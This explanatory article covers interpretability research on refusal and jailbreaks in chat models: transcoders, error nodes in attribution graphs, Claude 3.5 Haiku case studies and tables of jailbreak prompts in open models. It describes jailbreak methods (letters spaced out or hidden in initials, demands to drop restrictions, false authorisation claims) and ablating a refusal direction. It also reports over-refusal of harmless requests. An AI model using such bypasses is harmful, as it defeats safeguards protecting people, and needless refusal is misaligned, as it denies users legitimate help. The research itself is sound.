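# Refusal, jailbreak and harmful-request computation in transcoder error nodes

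## Refusal, transcoders and error nodes

Developers train a chat model first to predict the next word in a very large body of text, then to follow instructions and refuse those that could lead to harm. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make the model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to describe a neural network's computation in terms people can follow, study both refusal and jailbreaks. Since 2025, one of their main tools has been the attribution graph, which shows, for a single prompt, which internal components pushed the model towards its next word, which components pushed on those, and so on back to the words of the prompt.

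The components come from a dictionary, a trained set of directions that researchers use to decompose a model's activations (the numbers inside it), with only a few directions active at a time. Each direction is called a feature, and people can often give it a name, such as "harmful request". No dictionary reproduces the activations completely, so the graph includes error nodes for whatever the dictionary misses. In several graphs of refusals and jailbreak prompts, these nodes supply much of the input to the features that ought to explain the model's decision. A researcher who traces a refusal back to an error node learns the size of the unexplained contribution and where it entered the computation, but not why the model refused. Whether a dictionary with better training data would provide that explanation is an open question.

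### The refusal direction

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a long vector of numbers, called the residual stream, which starts as a fixed embedding of the token. Each layer adds to this vector using attention, which moves information from one token's vector to another's, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small network), which transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into logits, one score for every possible next token.

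Refusal turns out to have a simple handle in these vectors. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, on a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones. For each set they took the mean of the residual stream at a given layer, at one of the template tokens that follow the instruction, and subtracted:

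r = mean activation on harmful instructions − mean activation on harmless instructions

This difference in means is the refusal direction. Each combination of layer and token position gives a candidate for r, so they kept the one that best controlled refusal on held-out instructions while otherwise changing the model's behaviour least.

Arditi and colleagues then ablated the direction r, deleting the part of each activation that lies along it. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions from the public benchmark JailbreakBench. With r ablated, they refused less often and produced unsafe answers. When the researchers instead added r, the models refused harmless instructions as well. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the physical benefits of yoga, with the explanation that yoga can be dangerous. The researchers counted refusals by looking for stock phrases, a crude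 measure, and used a separate classifier, Llama Guard 2, to check whether the answers were unsafe.

They selected r for its effect on refusal, so the effect itself is expected, but it is surprising that a single direction was enough in 13 models from five families. The experiment found a direction that acts close to the refusal behaviour in chat models. Whether that direction already exists in base models, before chat training, is a separate question. The experiment reveals little about how a model gets from the words of a request to a large activation along r. An attribution graph ought to show those steps, and it could even start from r itself. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) points out that a graph can trace back from any direction in activation space, not only from an output token. It gives "Why did the model produce a refusal?" as an example of a question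 that calls for this, and adds that few people have tried it.

### Two kinds of dictionary

A model's own neurons are poor units for such a graph because most of them respond to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a model has more concepts than neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons. Dictionaries are meant to undo this spreading. They have many more features than the activation has dimensions, often at least 32 times as many according to *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), which describes an open-source library for building attribution graphs. Training pushes most of the features to zero on any given token.

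A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes an activation x and tries to give the same activation back:

SAE(x) = W_dec f(W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec ≈ x

The encoder matrix W_enc measures how strongly x points along each feature. The function f sets weak or negative values to zero, and the results are the feature activations. The decoder W_dec adds up one vector per active feature, each scaled by that feature's activation. The two b terms are constants. Training minimises the squared difference between the output and x, usually with a penalty on feature activations to keep them sparse.

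A transcoder has the same form, but training gives it a different target. It takes the input x of an MLP and tries to predict what the MLP will put out:

TC(x) = W_dec f(W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec ≈ MLP(x)

So an SAE reconstructs a state, and a transcoder imitates a computation. For graphs this matters a good deal. With SAEs, a researcher can find a feature in the activation before an MLP and another in the activation after it, but the path from one to the other still runs through the MLP's own tangle of neurons, and how strongly the earlier feature affects the later one depends on everything else in the prompt. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, showed that transcoders remove the tangle. The direct contribution of an earlier feature to a later one at the same token is just a product:

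(activation of the earlier feature) × (its decoder vector · the later feature's encoder vector)

Only the activation depends on the prompt. The dot product is fixed after training, so it describes a connection that holds on any input. Transcoder features were also about as easy to interpret as SAE features. In a blind comparison of 50 random features of each kind from one layer of Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder's features and 38 of the SAE's.

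A plain transcoder imitates one layer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the methods paper for attribution graphs in the form that most later work uses, prefer cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature takes its input at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The reconstruction of the MLP output at layer ℓ is then a sum over all features up to that layer:

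ŷ(ℓ) = W_dec(1→ℓ) a(1) + W_dec(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Here a(k) is the list of feature activations at layer k. Cross-layer transcoders make graphs shorter. When a model amplifies the same information through several layers in a row, a cross-layer transcoder can show one feature instead of the chain of near-identical features that single-layer transcoders show.

The two kinds of dictionary also fail differently. An SAE's error is the part of an activation that its features don't account for, whereas a transcoder's error is the part of the MLP's contribution on a given token that the transcoder doesn't reproduce. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge a further risk, which is that even a transcoder with no error on its training text might have learned a different function from the MLP's, one that gives the same outputs on that text but different outputs on unusual input. This risk is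 relevant to jailbreaks because many jailbreak prompts are deliberately unusual.

### The local replacement model

An attribution graph describes the original model indirectly, through a rewritten version that is valid for one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues call this version the local replacement model. The last step in building it produces the error nodes as a by-product.

Researchers first run the original model on the prompt and record its activations, then replace every MLP with a transcoder. The resulting replacement model can be run as it is, but it is a rather poor copy of the original. The largest cross-layer transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained on an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, about 88 of them active on an average token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent. With this transcoder in place of the MLPs, the most likely next token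 matched the original model's in about half of the test cases. The test was hard because they chose prompts on which the original model was right but less than 80 per cent confident. Even so, each layer's error becomes part of the next layer's input, so the errors compound.

The next step is to freeze the attention pattern and the normalisation denominators at their values from the original run. The attention pattern is the set of weights that determine how much each token draws from each other token, and the denominators are the numbers by which the model divides its activations to control their size. With both held constant, everything between one feature and the next is linear, and the only nonlinearity left is the function f inside the features.

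Last comes the correction. For every token and every layer, compute what the transcoder got wrong on this prompt,

e = MLP(x) − TC(x)

and add e to the transcoder's output as a constant. Since TC(x) + e = MLP(x), the layer now puts out exactly what the original layer did. The next layer therefore receives exactly the input it had before, and so on up to the logits, which match as well.

This match holds by construction for any transcoder, so it is no evidence that the transcoder is good. Even a transcoder that always output zero would pass, because e would then equal the whole MLP output. The stored e also no longer fits if the prompt changes or an activation is deliberately perturbed. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same perturbation in the original model and the local replacement model, the effects one layer later pointed in much the same direction (a cosine similarity of about 0.8,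 where 1 is perfect agreement), but the discrepancies grew substantially over the following layers. They also ablated features one at a time on 20 prompts and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the effects on later features and the influence the graph had predicted. So the graphs are decent guides to which features affect which, but are worse at predicting the effects of a perturbation many layers later.

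### Where the tracing stops

The graph has four kinds of node: the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the output logits. An edge gives the linear effect of one node on another. For two features, this is the activation of the earlier one times a fixed weight, summed over all the linear routes between them, including routes through the frozen attention. The edges into a feature add up to its total input before f acts on it. The method is attractive because one can list everything that drove any feature on any token, and by how much.

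Error nodes have outgoing edges for the same reason features do. The error vector e is in the residual stream, like anything else a layer writes there, so it can contribute to the input of later features. The weight of each edge is the size of the part of e that lines up with the later feature's encoder vector. If an error node contributes 60% of the input to a refusal feature, that number is as exact as any other in the graph.

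An error node affects later nodes but has no incoming edges. A feature has incoming edges because the encoder gives a formula for how its input depends on earlier nodes. The error e is only a recorded vector, the difference between the MLP's output and the transcoder's, so in the local replacement model it is a constant that stays the same whatever happens upstream. In the original model, the missed contribution did have causes, since the MLP computed it from x, and x came from the prompt. One could try to recover those causes by differentiating the original MLP, but that would bring back the tangled neurons that the transcoder was meant to replace. Ameisen and colleagues write that error nodes "pop out of nowhere". Where they dominate the tokens of a request, as in one refusal by Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku, nobody can trace the refusal back to the words that triggered it.

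A researcher can therefore learn something about the dictionary from an arrow from "error" to "refusal", but little about the kind of process at work in the model. The missing contribution might be a single concept for which the dictionary has no feature, a concept whose feature is active at the wrong strength, or many small inaccuracies that happen to add up along the refusal feature's encoder. These look alike in the graph because everything the transcoder missed at one token and one layer goes into one node. Ameisen and colleagues attribute part of the error to dictionary size, since no dictionary yet has a feature for every concept a model might know.

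Attention leaves a different gap, which no node marks. Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph shows what information moved from the request to the tokens where the answer begins, but not why the model attended to those parts of the request. Even a graph with no error nodes could miss a decision that the model made through its attention patterns. Ameisen and colleagues found this with a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War. The graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt but did not show how the model knew that B was correct.

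### Measuring how much of a graph is error

Hanna and colleagues warn that when much of the flow through a graph starts at error nodes, the graph may miss important mechanisms. To put a number on "much", Ameisen and colleagues define two scores. Both begin by taking the absolute value of every edge and rescaling each node's incoming edges so that they sum to 1. An edge weight of 0.3 then means that three-tenths of a node's input comes from that source. Call the matrix of these weights A. The strength of a path is the product of the weights along it, and the total influence of one node on another is the sum over all paths between them, of whatever length:

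B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The sum comes to an end because no path in the graph runs backwards.

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens through features alone. The rest starts at error nodes. The completeness score is a weighted average of the share of each node's input that comes from features or tokens rather than from error nodes, where each node's weight is its influence on the output.

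A toy graph shows the difference. Suppose a model is about to produce the first token of a refusal, and the graph contains only two features, a refusal feature and a harmful-request feature. The harmful-request feature is active when the user asks for something harmful, rather than on harmful words in general. The inputs are as follows.

| Node | Influence on output | Input from features | Input from tokens | Input from error |
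|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal token (the output) | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Refusal feature | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Harmful-request feature | 0.24 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The 0.8 in the top row comes from the refusal feature, and the 0.3 below it comes from the harmful-request feature. The harmful-request feature's influence on the output is therefore 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24.

Two routes lead from the prompt's tokens to the output without touching an error node. The short one goes through the refusal feature only and has strength 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The longer one goes through both features and has strength 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.192. The replacement score is their sum:

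0.8 × (0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.272, or about 0.27

The other 0.73 starts at error nodes, and 0.48 of it enters at a single point, the error that feeds the refusal feature. The reason for the refusal lies in the inputs to that feature, where the graph is weakest. The last step looks much better on its own, because four-fifths of the input to the output token comes from a feature with a readable name. But a reader learns from that name only that the model is refusing, which is already clear from the output.

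For completeness, give the output node its probability as a weight, as the pruning code of Ameisen and colleagues does. There is only one output here, so its weight is 1:

(1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.24 × 0.8) / (1 + 0.8 + 0.24) = 1.312 / 2.04 = 0.64

The same graph thus scores 0.27 on replacement and 0.64 on completeness. Completeness depends only on each node's direct inputs, averaged across the nodes. The refusal feature therefore counts as a satisfactory input to the output token, even though 60 per cent of its own input is error. That error lowers only the refusal feature's own share of the average. Replacement multiplies along the whole route, so a large error at one node lowers the contribution of every route through it. Ameisen and colleagues describe completeness as the score that gives more "partial credit".

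In fact the arithmetic ties the two together. The denominator, 2.04, is also the average number of steps from a source (a token or an error node) to the output, weighted by path strength. Write S for it, and

1 − replacement = S × (1 − completeness)

Here that is 0.728 = 2.04 × 0.357. Completeness measures how much error enters per step, while replacement measures how much has entered by the end of the path. Replacement therefore can never exceed completeness, and the gap between them widens as paths get longer.

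Real graphs show a similar pattern. Ameisen and colleagues score two dictionaries of 10 million features each on a sentence from patent text about telephone interviews. The cross-layer transcoder had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, while the single-layer transcoders had 0.78 and 0.37. If the published scores follow the convention above, the formula implies an average path of about 2 steps for the cross-layer transcoder and about 3 for the single-layer ones. This is consistent with the path lengths the paper reports for a different prompt, 2.3 and 3.7, which count only paths that start at tokens. A missing feature does more damage in a longer path because one break cuts off everything upstream of it.

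Scores from different papers are not always comparable. Researchers usually prune nodes with little influence from a graph before studying it, and a score for the pruned graph may count the dropped nodes as error. On one acronym prompt in *Circuit Tracing*, completeness fell from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.58 with 27, although the dictionary had not changed. Neuronpedia, a public website for inspecting features and graphs, reports scores under the same two names for a subgraph of features that someone has grouped by hand or by program. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) defines this variant as counting only the grouped features as explained.

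A dictionary's reconstruction error is also not a reliable guide to the scores. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) compares three SAE designs on graphs from 300 conversations. The design with the highest scores on both measures had slightly worse reconstruction per token than the standard SAE, with a normalised error of 0.167 against 0.162. The difference is tiny, but it is the opposite of what one would expect if lower error led to higher scores, and the paper offers no tested explanation. For a graph, it matters whether the error lies along directions that later features respond to, which an average over all directions does not measure.

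Both scores also use absolute values, so an error node that raises a refusal feature's activation counts the same as one that lowers it. This matters particularly for jailbreak prompts, where the first is an unexplained part of the model's defence and the second is an unexplained part of the attack. A researcher has to check the signed edges to tell them apart.

The position of the error in the toy graph also affects the scores. If a better dictionary removed the error that feeds the output token directly, and the refusal feature took over its share, the replacement score would rise from 0.27 to 0.34. If instead the 0.6 of error feeding the refusal feature turned out to belong to the harmful-request feature, which the old dictionary had captured too weakly, the replacement score would rise to 0.66 and completeness to 0.86, with the rest of the graph unchanged.

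## A refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku that its attribution graph could not explain

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a small production model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Anthropic's researchers traced several of its refusals with attribution graphs and could explain some of them well. In another refusal, they could trace the computation only as far as error nodes, just before the point where the model treated the request as harmful.

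### Refusals that the graphs did explain

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied refusals in Claude 3.5 Haiku, among many other tasks. Haiku's refusals very often begin with "I", so they built the graphs backwards from that word. For a plain request for instructions to make a bomb, the graph contains a readable chain of features. The word "bomb" activates features for bombs and weapons. These combine with the word "make" to activate features for making a bomb, which then activate features for requests about dangerous weapons. Together with features that mark the text as a conversation between a user and an assistant, the dangerous-weapons features activate a group of harmful-request and refusal features, which promote "I".

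Haiku sometimes has to work out that a request is dangerous. It will write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach or with ammonia, but it refuses to write one for cleaning with both, because the mixture gives off a toxic gas. In the graph for this refusal, features for the danger of mixing the two lead to harmful-request features and then to refusal features. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* tested this chain by suppressing one group of features at a time. Suppressing the danger features also reduced activity in the refusal features, and Haiku wrote the advertisement. When only the harmful-request features were suppressed, Haiku still had the information that the mixture is toxic, and it wrote something closer to a public safety announcement. This is fairly good evidence that the graph shows real steps in the model, since suppressing different steps changed the answer in different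 and sensible ways.

Lindsey and colleagues also made attribution graphs for 200 harmful requests from Sorry-Bench, a public benchmark, and found several dozen features that were consistently influential when Haiku refused. Features for particular harms, such as blackmail and assassination, were upstream of a general harmful-request feature. The features for particular harms were active mostly in the kind of text used for pretraining, while the general harmful-request features were active mostly in conversations. They suggest that a model learns about many separate kinds of harm during pretraining, and that chat training then connects these to a new, general concept of a harmful request.

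The most detailed case is a jailbreak that partly worked. The prompt hid the word "bomb" in the initials of a nonsense phrase and asked Haiku to work out the word and explain how to make a bomb. Haiku wrote the word, complied for one sentence and then declined to give details. In the graph, separate groups of features each promoted a piece of the word, and nothing combined the pieces into the concept of a bomb before Haiku wrote the word.

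Haiku did not refuse immediately after writing the word either. Two features related to harmful requests or refusals were active then, but only at about 30 and 10 per cent of their highest level on the plain request. The features for making a bomb became active only later, on Haiku's own statement that it was about to explain how to make one. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that Haiku had represented the request as being about a bomb, but not as a request to make one. When they artificially activated one of the "make a bomb" features right after the word, harmful-request features became active too, and Haiku could refuse at once. Activating features that respond to the word "bomb" in more general contexts had much less effect, raising the probability of a refusal to 6 per cent at most.

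The graph was less useful for explaining why Haiku switched from complying to refusing at the start of its next sentence. Features for new sentences seemed to help produce the word "However". When the researchers switched those features off and kept the attention patterns fixed, Haiku mostly dropped the "However" and refused directly. When they let the attention patterns change, Haiku kept complying. The important effect therefore came through changes in the attention patterns, which attribution graphs do not explain.

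Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and most of the cases they published come from that quarter.

### The jailbreak that failed

A month later, Brian Chen and Jack Lindsey described a less successful case in "Life of an unsuccessful jailbreak", part of the April 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. The evidence is informal, and Anthropic asks readers to treat these updates like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

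The prompt, another disguised request, spelled "bomb" in spaced capital letters and asked Haiku to put the letters together and explain how to make one. Haiku refused. Chen and Lindsey had chosen the prompt as a comparison for the jailbreak that partly worked. They expected its effect to fall between those of that jailbreak and the plain request, so that Haiku would come a little closer to complying but still refuse.

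The graph broadly resembles the one for the plain request. Haiku joins the letters into the word "bomb", which activates features for bombs and weapons. These activate harmful-request and refusal features, and Haiku begins to refuse. But Chen and Lindsey found no features that seemed specific to making a bomb. The features for "bomb" led directly to those for harmful requests, except that one of the earliest harmful-request features also received a weak input from the word "make".

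This is a problem for the March explanation, in which Haiku refuses only once it has recognised that the user wants to make a bomb. Chen and Lindsey found that one "bomb" feature promotes several harmful-request features, but it cannot explain the refusal by itself, because it is even more active when a user asks in plain words how to detect a bomb, and Haiku answers that question. When they set this feature aside and traced back from the early harmful-request features, they reached mostly error nodes.

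The gap is one step further upstream than in the toy graph of the previous section, where most of the error fed the refusal feature. Here the graph has readable names for the steps from "harmful request" onwards, but it does not show what made Haiku treat this request as harmful, which is what a researcher would most want to know. Chen and Lindsey give no replacement or completeness score, so readers cannot compare the size of the gap with, for example, the replacement score of 0.45 that Zenity Labs reports for a graph of an open model. The graphs in the March paper also merge the errors of all layers into a single node per token, so a reader can see at which token unexplained input entered, but not at which layer.

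### Changing the verb

The graph was still useful because it put so little weight on the verb. This suggested that Haiku would still refuse if "make" were replaced with "detect", even though the request would then be harmless. Chen and Lindsey tried this, and Haiku refused with almost the same first sentence as before. They ran several more of these black-box tests, in which they changed the prompt and examined only the answer. The pattern is easiest to see next to the March results.

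| How the prompt gave the word | Asked how to make one | Asked how to detect one |
|---|---|---|
| Written normally | Refused | Answered |
| Spaced letters, with an instruction to join them | Refused | Refused |
| Spaced letters in an otherwise ordinary question | Not reported | Refused |
| Hidden in the initials of a phrase | Partly answered, then refused | Answered |

The verb decides whether Haiku refuses when the word is written normally, but not when its letters are spaced out. The spacing alone is enough to make Haiku refuse a question it would otherwise answer. So the failed jailbreak made Haiku more inclined to refuse than an ordinary question does, rather than being a weaker version of the successful one. The original pair of answers could not have shown this, because Haiku refused both the plain request and the spelled-out one. Chen and Lindsey say the graph led them to check. The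 post shows one answer per prompt and gives no refusal rates, so the size of the effect is unknown.

On its own, the weak connection from "make" was poor evidence that the verb didn't matter, because some of the verb's influence could have reached the refusal through the error nodes, where the graph cannot trace it. But Haiku still refused after the verb changed, so any such influence was not necessary for the refusal. Whatever the error nodes contributed probably had more to do with the spelling, or with the combination of the spelling and the word, than with what the user wanted to do.

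### Why Haiku refused something nobody had asked for

In the harmless version, the user asked how to detect a bomb, but Haiku replied that it does not give advice about creating explosives or weapons. To find out where "creating" came from, Chen and Lindsey built another graph starting from that word.

By then Haiku had already written the opening of a refusal, and the sentence had to continue with something that Haiku would refuse to do. In the graph, the concept of a bomb from earlier in the text combined with features for refusing to promote a verb such as "making". On this reading, Haiku filled in a plausible bad thing to do with a bomb rather than misreading the user's verb. In the half-successful jailbreak, Haiku also tended to finish a sentence as it had begun, but there this kept it complying for longer.

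Chen and Lindsey checked this by suppressing groups of features and letting Haiku finish the sentence. When they suppressed the group that promotes the word "bomb", the group that promotes "making" fell to 1 per cent of its original activation. Haiku then declined to help with identifying or detecting specific individuals or groups, which it normally refuses to do but is unrelated to bombs. When they suppressed the refusal group instead, the activation of the "making" group vanished, and the sentence continued with "bomb detection", which accurately described the user's question but is not something Haiku normally refuses to help with.

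These results fit the explanation well, but they account only for the later words of the refusal. The first words came before "creating" and made that word likely. To explain why Haiku began to refuse, one has to go back to the harmful-request features, and therefore to the error nodes.

### What might be in the missing part

Chen and Lindsey say their method fails to explain why Haiku ultimately refuses, which they attribute largely to the error nodes that feed the harmful-request features. They guess that Haiku may have seen jailbreaks with spelled-out words during training and learned to refuse prompts that look like them. If so, one would hope to find a feature for obscured text that is active on various jailbreaks in the fine-tuning data and feeds the harmful-request features, but they did not find one.

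This absence is weak evidence either way. If Haiku represents obscured text but the transcoder has no feature for it, the effect of that representation would end up in the error nodes, and the graph would look the same. But the guess has to be fairly specific, because hiding the word in initials also obscures it, and Haiku answered the harmless question in that form. Haiku may have joined the spaced letters into a word internally but not the initials, in which case the refusal might depend on both an odd spelling and a recognised dangerous word. Spelling out a harmless word in the same way would be an obvious control, but the post does not report one.

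The transcoder can fail more completely on stranger text. In the Haiku refusal mentioned earlier, where error nodes dominated the tokens of the request, the request was for malware and was written in scrambled letters and capitals. Ameisen and colleagues do not find the errors surprising, since the prompt is far from typical text and the transcoder probably predicts the MLP outputs badly there. The failure on the spelled-out request is subtler, because the transcoder had features that detected the word, and the graph stopped explaining the computation only at the next step.

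Part of the explanation may also lie outside the error nodes, in attention. The November edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes an experiment in which Haiku correctly answered all 129 two-option multiple-choice questions. When the researchers put a statement of harmful intent before each question, accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent, although in 93 per cent of cases a "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option than on the wrong one. Accuracy fell because a refusal feature, active when the model detects harm and offers an alternative, combined with features for harmful phrases inside attention heads and reduced the attention Haiku paid to the right option. Suppressing the refusal feature alone raised accuracy to 93 per cent.

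This mechanism would not appear in an attribution graph either. Nobody has reported testing whether the spelled-out request involves anything similar. Error was also a problem in the November experiment. The dictionary was a crosscoder, which decomposes activations from several layers together, and Anthropic notes that what it failed to reconstruct also interacted with the refusal feature in ways the researchers had not fully characterised.

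### Feature labels from narrow data

The claim that the graph had no features for making a bomb depends on how people label features. They usually collect the texts on which a feature is most active, called a feature visualisation, and look for what those texts have in common. A careful reader of the published graph could have objected to Chen and Lindsey, because the visualisations of a few of its features seem to be about making bombs.

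They had labelled those features using a different, internal set of texts, and they argue that the public visualisations mislead. They wrote more varied prompts and measured how active the features were. One feature from the "bomb" group responds to the word or idea of a bomb in many settings, but it had looked specific to making bombs because the public texts contained mostly that setting. On a username containing the letters "bomb", it reached about 115 per cent of the highest activation in its public visualisation. It reached about 112 per cent on a request for a meme about the bomb emoji, and only 89 per cent on a short question about how to make a bomb.

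None of the short prompts activated the harmful-request feature as strongly as its top public examples did. A question about making a bomb reached about 79 per cent of that level, a question about the contents of a notorious book of bomb-making instructions reached 78 per cent, and a question about chemical weapons reached 68 per cent. These results support the broader label, but less decisively than those for the "bomb" feature.

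According to Ameisen and colleagues, the visualisations drew on public text from Common Corpus, the Pile (without its books) and two sets of conversations, one of which was LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real chats with language models. Even this mixture gave the wrong impression of some features. The data used for visualisation is also separate from the data used to train the dictionary. If the training data is too narrow, a feature can be missing from the dictionary. Narrow visualisation data can make a feature that is in the dictionary look more specific than it is, or hide its connection with refusals. A low count of refusal features may therefore come from the visualisation data, and this has to be ruled out before blaming the training data.

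### What the transcoder learned from

Ameisen and colleagues trained Haiku's transcoder on "a mix of pretraining and finetuning data", though they do not give the proportions. The fine-tuning data for such a model contains conversations between a human and an assistant, so the error nodes cannot be explained by the transcoder having been trained only on web text, with no user requests. For the transcoders of their 18-layer research model, which had no chat training, they did use only pretraining data.

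The April post presumably used the same cross-layer transcoder as the March paper, with 30 million features, since it applied the same method to a prompt left over from that work. Ameisen and colleagues trained their largest Haiku transcoder, which is this size, on about 16 billion tokens. It had an average of 235 active features per token and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent. That is nearly twice the error of the best transcoder for the 18-layer model, which had a third as many features. A larger transcoder might well have done better on Haiku, since the error fell as the researchers added features.

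A lack of conversations therefore cannot be the whole reason for this failure. The graph also shows that the transcoder had learned harmful-request and refusal features, which one would expect conversations to supply, and that both were active on the spelled-out prompt. The part missing from the graph came before these features. The training data could still be to blame in a narrower way. For example, the mix may have contained too few disguised requests for the transcoder to learn how Haiku handles them. The published details neither support nor exclude this.

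The same research does contain evidence that web text is a poor source of refusal features. Lindsey and colleagues remark that their dictionaries trained only on pretraining data "had very few refusal features". They say this in one sentence and give no count, but it fits their idea that chat training creates the general concept of a harmful request.

Another experiment in their paper shows that such dictionaries can still capture some of what happens in conversations. It used a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the known biases of a reward model, the system that scores a model's answers during training. The transcoder for this model had 10 million features and was trained only on pretraining data, which included invented documents about those biases. One of its features represented the biases. It was active on all 100 short prompts in chat format, but on only 1 of the 100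 when the researchers removed the format. The transcoder learned this feature from documents rather than chats, yet the feature also detected the concept in the chat model during conversations.

Dictionaries trained on web text may thus miss mainly the concepts that a model learns in chat training, and capture older concepts that the chat model reuses. Chen and Lindsey guess that Haiku learned to recognise spelled-out jailbreaks during chat training. If so, a web-text dictionary would have difficulty capturing that recognition. But the training data for Haiku's transcoder included conversations, and the transcoder still missed whatever led to this refusal.

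## Error nodes in attribution graphs of jailbreak prompts in open models

Outside researchers can trace open models, whose weights are public, if someone has trained transcoders for them, but they cannot trace Claude 3.5 Haiku because Anthropic has released neither the model nor its transcoder. Hanna and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that case studies of refusal and jailbreaks existed, but no systematic study using attribution graphs. The figures for open models come mainly from a security company's blog posts and a 2026 paper by a university group. Error nodes are prominent in both, but neither source reports whether they account for more of the graph on harmful prompts than on similar harmless ones, so it is hard to tell whether the harmful prompts are responsible.

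### What the public transcoders learned from

Zenity Labs' *Interpreting Jailbreaks and Prompt Injections with Attribution Graphs* (2025) and its appendix trace three small chat models, Google's Gemma-2-2B-it and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B. Zenity says it used per-layer transcoders, each of which imitates a single layer, but does not name the release. The transcoders are probably among the sets that Hanna and colleagues list as compatible with their library, *circuit-tracer*.

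The per-layer set for Gemma 2 on that list comes from Gemma Scope, a collection of dictionaries that Google DeepMind released in 2024. Hanna and colleagues trained their own for Qwen3. mwhanna's Hugging Face collection, *Qwen-3 Transcoders*, has sets for five models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, including both Qwen3 models that Zenity traced. Another public release, bluelightai's *Qwen3 Cross-layer Transcoders*, is a different kind from the one Zenity describes.

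The Gemma transcoders were probably trained on a base model and the Qwen3 transcoders on chat models. *circuit-tracer* loads the Gemma Scope transcoders with the base model, Gemma-2-2B, but Zenity traced the instruction-tuned chat version, Gemma-2-2B-it. If Zenity used these transcoders, they were trained to imitate the MLPs of a slightly different model from the one in the graph. Chat training changes the MLP weights, so this mismatch could cause some of the error, whatever text the transcoders were trained on. The Qwen3 sets are named after the chat models. Alibaba puts "Base" in the names of its base models, and the word appears in the names of bluelightai's sets but not in these.

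The training text is harder to establish. Neuronpedia's page for one layer of the Qwen3-4B set lists 163,840 features and, under "Dataset", a version of the Pile without copyrighted material. It is unclear from the page whether the transcoder was trained on this text or Neuronpedia took its examples for each feature from it. The two texts can differ, as they did in the Haiku work. The release page for the same set, mwhanna's *qwen3-4b-transcoders*, contains only a licence. Hanna and Ameisen, who used the Qwen3 sets to study planning, describe their size and activation function but not their training text. For Gemma Scope, Hanna and colleagues list the model but not the training text.

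Web text is a reasonable guess for the training data in both cases. Attributing the errors in Zenity's Qwen3 graphs to a lack of conversations in that data depends on this guess.

### Five graphs from a security company

Zenity sells security for AI agents. Its posts are exploratory, and the writer doesn't claim to have enough information for definitive conclusions. The writer chose the examples from many graphs because they suggested interesting research. Each row of the table is one prompt. The scores are for unpruned graphs, so differences in pruning don't affect them.

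| Model | Type of prompt | Answer | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B-it | Harmful request, a refusal, then a demand to drop all restrictions | Complied | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-4B | Politically sensitive question placed inside a document | Partly refused | 0.45 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Harmful request, a refusal, then a claim of authorisation | Partly complied | 0.28 | 0.79 |
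| Qwen3-1.7B | Phishing request | Refused | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | The same phishing request with an added instruction about format | Complied | 0.35 | 0.84 |

In the three graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, between 65 and 72 per cent of the influence on the output starts at error nodes. The share is 55 per cent for Qwen3-4B and 40 per cent for Gemma.

The difference in replacement score between the Gemma prompt (0.60) and the Qwen3-4B prompt (0.45) could come entirely from path length, so it doesn't show that the transcoders worked better on the Gemma prompt. Both graphs have a completeness score of 0.87, which means about the same share of error enters at each step. The formula relating the two scores gives an average path of about 3 steps in the Gemma graph and about 4 in the Qwen3-4B graph. Longer paths would not be surprising in Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers to Gemma 2 2B's 26, according to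 *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026). The Qwen3-1.7B graphs have lower completeness scores, so more error does enter them at each step.

The number of active features also affects the replacement score. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) scored four transcoder designs on the same 100 prompts. The design with the worst reconstruction had the second-highest replacement score, which the paper attributes to its 452 active features per token, compared with 360 or fewer in the other designs. More active features give a graph more routes that avoid error nodes. Zenity's models have different transcoders, so ranking the models by score gives only weak evidence of how well anyone understands their refusals.

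The two phishing prompts make a better comparison because they share a model and a transcoder. Qwen3-1.7B refused one and complied with the other, yet their scores are almost equal. This single pair gives no sign that refusals are harder to trace than compliance.

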